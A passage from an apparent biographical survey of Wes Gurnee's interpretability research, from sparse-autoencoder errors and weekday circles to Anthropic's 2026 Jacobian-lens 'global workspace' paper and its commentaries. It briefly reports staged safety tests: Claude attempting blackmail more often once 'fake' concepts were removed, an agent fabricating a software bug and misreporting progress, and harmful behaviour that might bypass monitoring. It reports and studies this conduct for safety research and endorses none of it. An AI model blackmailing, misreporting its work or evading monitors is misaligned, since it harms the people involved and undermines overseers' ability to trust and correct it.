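Lee and Heimersheim reran the comparison that October in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024). They reproduced Gurnee's result with his baseline and then tried more realistic ones. They subtracted one real activation from another, both from unrelated text, and moved the original along that difference. They also did this with artificial activations that had the same overall statistics as real ones. These shifts changed the predictions about as much as the SAE's errors did. The gap nearly vanished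 in layer 6, which they studied most closely. It varied in other layers, and they did not explain why.

The better baseline therefore weakens the case for the word "pathological", but it doesn't change how much the SAE distorts the model's predictions. A reconstruction that distorts them as much as a step toward unrelated text does is still a poor substitute for the original activation. Both studies used GPT-2 small, so Gurnee's question about whether the model itself caused the problem is still open.

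His claim that the errors are systematic has more support. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that a linear formula can predict about half of the error from the original activation, and that larger SAEs struggle mostly with the same passages as smaller ones. His warning about relying on substitute goals also has support. According to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026), SAEs trained on networks with random weights often score about as well on reconstruction and interpretability as those trained on real models. *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, 2025) offers a partial remedy. Adjusting the rest of the model to work with a fixed SAE removed 30% to 55% of the loss in predictive accuracy the SAE had caused.

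### Days of the week in a circle

Gurnee had listed possible causes of SAE error, including features that no single direction can represent. Two months later he coauthored a paper about such features, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024). He is fourth of the five authors, with Joshua Engels first and Tegmark last, and the main text does not list individual contributions.

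The days of the week are the main example. On a straight line from Monday to Sunday, the two ends would be far apart although the days are neighbors. A circle avoids this. If α numbers the days from 0 to 6, each day can sit at

$$\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right).$$

Engels and colleagues counted a pair of numbers as a two-dimensional feature only if it could not be split into two independent features, or into features that are never active together. They noted that latitude and longitude might fail this test, because a model could store them as two separate quantities. The circle passes because its two coordinates constrain each other; for example, when the first is 1, the second must be 0.

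To find such features automatically, the team grouped SAE features that point in similar directions and looked at the shape each group traced out. In GPT-2 they found circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century. They then tested GPT-2 and two larger models on 49 questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B got 31 right, Llama 3 8B got 29, and GPT-2 got only 8, about what guessing would give. So a model can have the circle without being able to calculate with it.

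In the two larger models, the team moved the activation for one day to another day's point on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this redirected the answer almost as effectively as copying the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. This is stronger evidence that a model uses its representation than the time neuron provided, because the team predicted which answer each change should produce and tested every combination of days.

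In later work, *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) accept the circle but dispute how models use it. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February, rather than moving six steps around the circle. When the team copied the intermediate result into an ordinary addition problem, the model usually answered 14, or sometimes 114. Both findings can be true because the model uses the circle to identify the starting month, and changing that month changes the answer however the model does the sum.

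Engels and colleagues had also found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly toward Sunday on the circle, which suggested that the model represents time continuously. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) reproduced the shift in Llama 3.1 8B but doubted that it had anything to do with time. Clock times moved a day by at most 6 degrees, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in another direction changed it by more than an hour. They concluded that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. Weekdays are already a discrete set, so the result may not carry over to colors or places.

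### Other papers and the thesis

Gurnee worked on two other papers in 2024. He, Vedang Lad and Tegmark deleted and swapped layers in language models and proposed that the models process their input in four broad stages. He also worked with Andy Arditi, Nanda and others to study how chat models represent the decision to refuse a harmful request.

MIT's Operations Research Center accepted Gurnee's thesis, *Towards an Artificial Neuroscience*, in February 2025. Bertsimas is the only adviser listed, although Tegmark coauthored the best-known chapter. Bertsimas also supported Gurnee during his work on that chapter, as did an early-career grant from Open Philanthropy.

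After an introduction, the thesis covers sparse probing in its second chapter, universal neurons in the third, and places and dates in the fourth. The fifth connects the earlier search for short equations to language models. Gurnee tested whether models can learn the behavior of a physical system from examples in the prompt, and found internal representations that track the system's state. The four subjects in the abstract do not include the SAE test or the weekday circle. Although the thesis discusses the safety of more powerful future systems, it covers only open models, which any researcher can download and inspect.

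## Research at Anthropic: from circuit tracing to the Jacobian lens

Gurnee joined Anthropic's interpretability team after graduate school, according to MATS. The exact date is not on record, but he probably joined in early 2025 or slightly before, since MIT accepted his thesis in February 2025 and his name was on two long Anthropic papers by the end of March.

*Circuit Tracing* describes a method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The team trained a replacement for the model's neuron layers, called a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates their computation using only a few active features at a time. For any prompt, the researchers could then draw a graph showing which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. In one test, described in IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, Claude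 had to write a line rhyming with "grab it." A feature for "rabbit" became active before the model had written any of the line, and the researchers could change the line by removing that feature or inserting another. Emmanuel Ameisen was the lead author of *Circuit Tracing*, according to Latent Space's *The Utility of Interpretability*, and Gurnee was fourth. On the *Biology* paper, Gurnee was second of 27 authors, after Jack Lindsey, according to the citation in Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*. His place in these lists suggests that he played a large part in the work, but doesn't show which experiments were his.

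### Counting characters along a curve

A graph of this kind explains one prompt. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues instead studied one skill of Claude 3.5 Haiku across many prompts. When a text has line breaks at a fixed width, the model puts its own breaks in about the right places. This is difficult because the model receives text as tokens rather than letters. It has to infer the width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current one, and determine whether the next word will fit.

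The team found that the count lies on a curve in the residual stream. As the line grows, the activation moves along the curve, so the points for 41 and 42 characters are close together and those for 20 and 60 are far apart. The curve winds through about six dimensions, a compromise between a straight line, which would make neighboring counts hard to tell apart, and a separate direction for each count, which would use far too many dimensions. Like the weekday circle that Gurnee had studied with Engels and Tegmark, the curve is a feature that no single direction can represent.

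The model then compares the count with the line width. Attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier positions it reads from, do this by rotating one curve so that it best matches the other when the count is a certain distance short of the width. Different heads respond to different distances, and together they give a good estimate of the space left. The model represents that estimate and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a straight boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. If 7 characters are left and the next word needs 9, the activation falls on the side that produces a line break.

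The team tested this account by trying to make the model miscount. Inserting "@@", a marker in some code listings, drew attention heads away from the last line break and disrupted the count. Sparse features still helped explain the mechanism, since each covered a stretch of the curve. But a list of them would look like separate detectors, and the rotation makes sense only for the curve as a whole.

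### The Jacobian lens

On July 6, 2026, Anthropic published a much broader study by Gurnee, Sofroniew and 14 colleagues, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Gurnee is the first author. He and Lindsey, who supervised the project, conceived the method and the connection to theories of consciousness. Gurnee also worked on the first implementation, led the later development, and ran the early experiments on whether the method could reveal steps in a model's internal reasoning.

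The research draws on global workspace theory, which describes the brain as many specialized systems that work separately and unconsciously. Under this theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that all of these systems can read. People can usually put such information into words, so the team looked for activations in Claude that dispose it to say particular words, whether or not it says them.

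Suppose someone slightly changes the residual stream *h* at layer ℓ and position *t*. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final residual stream, *z*, at that position and later ones. A table called the Jacobian gives the size of each of these effects, as long as the original change is small. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses the average of many such tables:

$$J_\ell=\underset{\text{prompts},\;t\,\le\,t'}{\text{mean}}\;\frac{\partial z_{t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}.$$

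The average runs over the position *t* of the change, the position *t′* of the effect, and 1,000 prompts that resemble the model's training text. To produce a ranked list of words, the lens multiplies an activation by *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> and converts the result into word scores the same way the model does after its last layer. The lens also gives each word in the vocabulary a direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector.

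Averaging matters because an activation can have an unusual effect in a single prompt. In the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is," strengthening the representation of a spider makes the model more likely to say "8." A Jacobian from that prompt alone might translate "spider" as "8." If the same activation raises the score of "8" by 3 in only one prompt out of ten and the score of "spider" by 1 in all ten, the averages are 0.3 and 1, so the J-lens lists "spider" first.

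An older tool, the logit lens, skips *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> and converts an intermediate activation directly into word scores. This works well near the end of a network but gives mostly noise in earlier layers, where the model uses different coordinates. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues compared the two lenses on six sets of prompts with a known intermediate step. The J-lens found that step more reliably on all six, though its lead was modest on two. A J-lens built from ten prompts instead of the full 1,000 still beat the logit lens.

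The J-space is the set of activations that a small number of J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, can produce when added together in positive amounts. Without this limit, J-lens vectors could produce practically any activation, because there are more words than dimensions. A comment on LessWrong's *A global workspace in language models* pointed out that some early readers mistook the J-space for a subspace, a flat slice of the residual stream.

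### From soccer to rugby

In one of the simplest experiments, the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" appeared strongly in the J-lens, and the model answered "Soccer." The team ran the prompt again, this time exchanging soccer for rugby inside the network. If *V* holds the two J-lens vectors and *c* lists how much of each the activation contains, the edit is

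$$h_{\text{new}}=h+V\,(\sigma(c)-c),$$

where σ swaps the two entries of *c*. For example, if *c* is (5, 1), the edit subtracts 4 units of soccer and adds 4 units of rugby. The rest of the activation stays the same. After the edit, the model answered "Rugby."

That alone proves little, because J-lens vectors are constructed to be directions that make a model say certain words. To test whether the model's own representation of a concept works through them, the team recorded the activation just before Claude replied to "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the resulting vector into a J-space part, made of 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. The team then scaled the two parts to equal strength and repeated the swap with each.

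They ran a similar test on 90 questions with an unspoken middle step, like the one about the animal that spins webs, where swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. The team estimated each middle step from other prompts that implied it, and the J-space part held roughly 10–15% of the variance.

| What the team swapped | Naming an item: target in top five | Two-step question: target answer first |
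|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row explains much of the row above it. Changing the remainder can still affect the answer, but mostly because later layers turn the change back into J-space content. The two-step results are stronger evidence because the model never has to output the middle step. Swapping the middle step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which is evidence against the idea that the "spider" vector simply contains some "8."

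Other tasks bypass the J-space. When the team replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Sonnet 4.5 processed a Spanish passage, the model identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The line-breaking task from Gurnee's 2025 paper gave a similar result. When the model continued a wrapped text, no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the model was asked how long the line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

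The team also removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position, except those for words the model was about to say. In the heaviest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero, while sentiment classification and multiple-choice answers hardly suffered. Another test examined whether a single-word swap could redirect several questions about a country, month, animal or number. Only 76 of 192 swaps put the expected answer first. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words, perhaps because the model represents small numbers in a form that the J-lens misses.

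### Uses and stated limits

In safety audits, the J-lens can reveal concepts missing from a model's output. When Sonnet 4.5 read a staged blackmail test, for example, the lens revealed "fake" and "fictional". Removing such concepts raised the model's blackmail attempts from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. Nanda, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), was cautious about this increase. Removing the vectors also makes the model less likely to write that it is in a test, and this alone could change what it writes next.

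Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also used their account to design a form of training. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 mid-task, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical principles, without ever training its behavior in the tasks themselves. On a test where an agent had fabricated a software bug and then had to report on its progress, the average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the J-lens vectors for words such as "ethical" and "honestly" raised it to 0.22. Nanda liked the technique but thought that several other theories of language models could have led to it.

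The team reported several limitations of the lens. It has vectors only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a list containing "spider," "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them. Some lists make no sense to human readers. The lens finds little in the first third of the network, and the team could not tell whether it was missing something there or there was nothing to find. They also did not know what causes a concept to enter the J-space. They did not call the method sufficient for monitoring, because a harmful behavior that training has made automatic might bypass the J-space, as line breaking does.

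The researchers took no position on whether Claude has subjective experience, and limited their claims to what the information does in the model. Their wording still invited a stronger reading. In *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026), Axios counted more than 200 uses of the word "conscious" in the paper. Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), refers freely to what Claude "thinks," but states that the results don't show whether Claude feels anything or is conscious in the way people are.

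### Does it hold in other models?

Anthropic published three invited commentaries alongside the paper. One was by Nanda, Gurnee's former mentor, who now leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, a competitor of Anthropic. Nanda thought the evidence for some kind of working memory in the model was overwhelming. He was less sure of the memory's detailed properties, and expected the J-lens to be more useful for suggesting explanations of odd behavior than for confirming them.

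Nanda also repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, two researchers he was mentoring at MATS. They built the lens from 25 prompts. Tests involving other languages and typing errors worked, and swaps had a weak effect on what the model reported. On two-step facts, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the middle step, so the test couldn't show that the model relied on the middle step. Nanda suspected that the questions were too easy. The poetry and arithmetic results failed to replicate, possibly because his team made mistakes or because Qwen is less capable. Ferreira da Silva writes in *Francisco Ferreira da Silva's Shortform* that many of the key results have been replicated on this model. That is fair but incomplete, because the original poetry and arithmetic results were among those Nanda had found most convincing.

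The J-lens did worse in a test on GPT-2, reported in the LessWrong post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*. It ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers. It also did worse than the logit lens on a task where, according to the theory behind it, it should have done better. Too little data is an unlikely explanation, because increasing the number of text sequences from 30 to 150 changed almost nothing and the original needed few prompts.

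Model size is a more plausible explanation for the J-lens's failure on GPT-2. The July paper studied Claude models far larger than GPT-2 and left open whether small models have a workspace at all. Within the Claude family, swaps of the middle step succeeded less often in Haiku 4.5 (54%) than in Sonnet 4.5 (70%). The choice of measure may also explain part of the GPT-2 result, because the J-lens was worse than the logit lens at predicting Sonnet's next token too. The failure is therefore weak evidence against the findings on Claude, but it is a reason to check the J-lens on each model before relying on it. The J-lens can be useful in models of intermediate size, such as the version of Llama 3.1 8B in which Shone and Dunlap used it to read the output of single neurons.

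To study what the J-space leaves out, Viswanath split concept vectors in the same way in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and inserted each part separately. He found that the part outside the J-space still affected the model, even though the model denied noticing it. This fits the original claim that reports depend on the J-space. It also means that a model's account of its own state, or a list of words from the J-lens, can omit something that influences the model's behavior.

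### Is it a global workspace?

The cognitive neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the version of the theory that inspired much of the work, wrote the most enthusiastic commentary, calling the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They were struck that the structure had emerged in training without anyone designing it. But they listed differences from the brain, where signals loop back and sustain one another. In Claude, information passes through the layers once for each token and returns to earlier layers only through the text Claude writes.

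In their first draft, Dehaene and Naccache objected that nobody had shown "ignition," the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. The Anthropic team then fed the model blends of two country names. Early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, while layers from about 38% of the way through the network settled sharply on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache had also thought 25 simultaneous concepts a lot, since human working memory holds three or four items. The team addressed this with another test, in which Claude read a list of unrelated words. Only about six of the words were present in the J-space at any moment, and one or two in any single layer.

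The third commentary came from Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious or have moral status. They accepted that some representations in Claude are available for reasoning and report in a way that others are not, but were not yet convinced that these form one unified system with shared mechanisms. The J-lens selects vectors for their influence on future output, so their wide influence does not show that they form a single system. A workspace in the full sense of the theory would also have to connect specialized modules, and the Anthropic team had not shown that Claude has any.

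Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist whom Anthropic had not invited, made a similar point much more forcefully in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*. According to *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, Hoel argued that the team had dropped most requirements for a workspace except those that come naturally with being able to report something. He added that the logit lens already captures much of the same structure, as the team had acknowledged. The first objection is stronger, but it applies to the name "global workspace" rather than to the finding that a small part of a representation controls what the model can report and reason with. The second concerns how new the tool is and does not affect the swap experiments.

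The reviewers disagreed most about subjective experience. Dehaene and Naccache expect the question of subjective feeling to dissolve once science explains how conscious information is processed. Butlin and colleagues called the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that mechanistic interpretability has produced, but remained "highly uncertain" that the models have any experience. They noted that experience might require a living body or some other condition that all conscious humans share. Nanda said the paper had not changed his view of the question much.

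MATS lists Gurnee in Anthropic's "Model Psych and Biology" group but gives no date. The July 2026 paper is the latest dated record of his work there.
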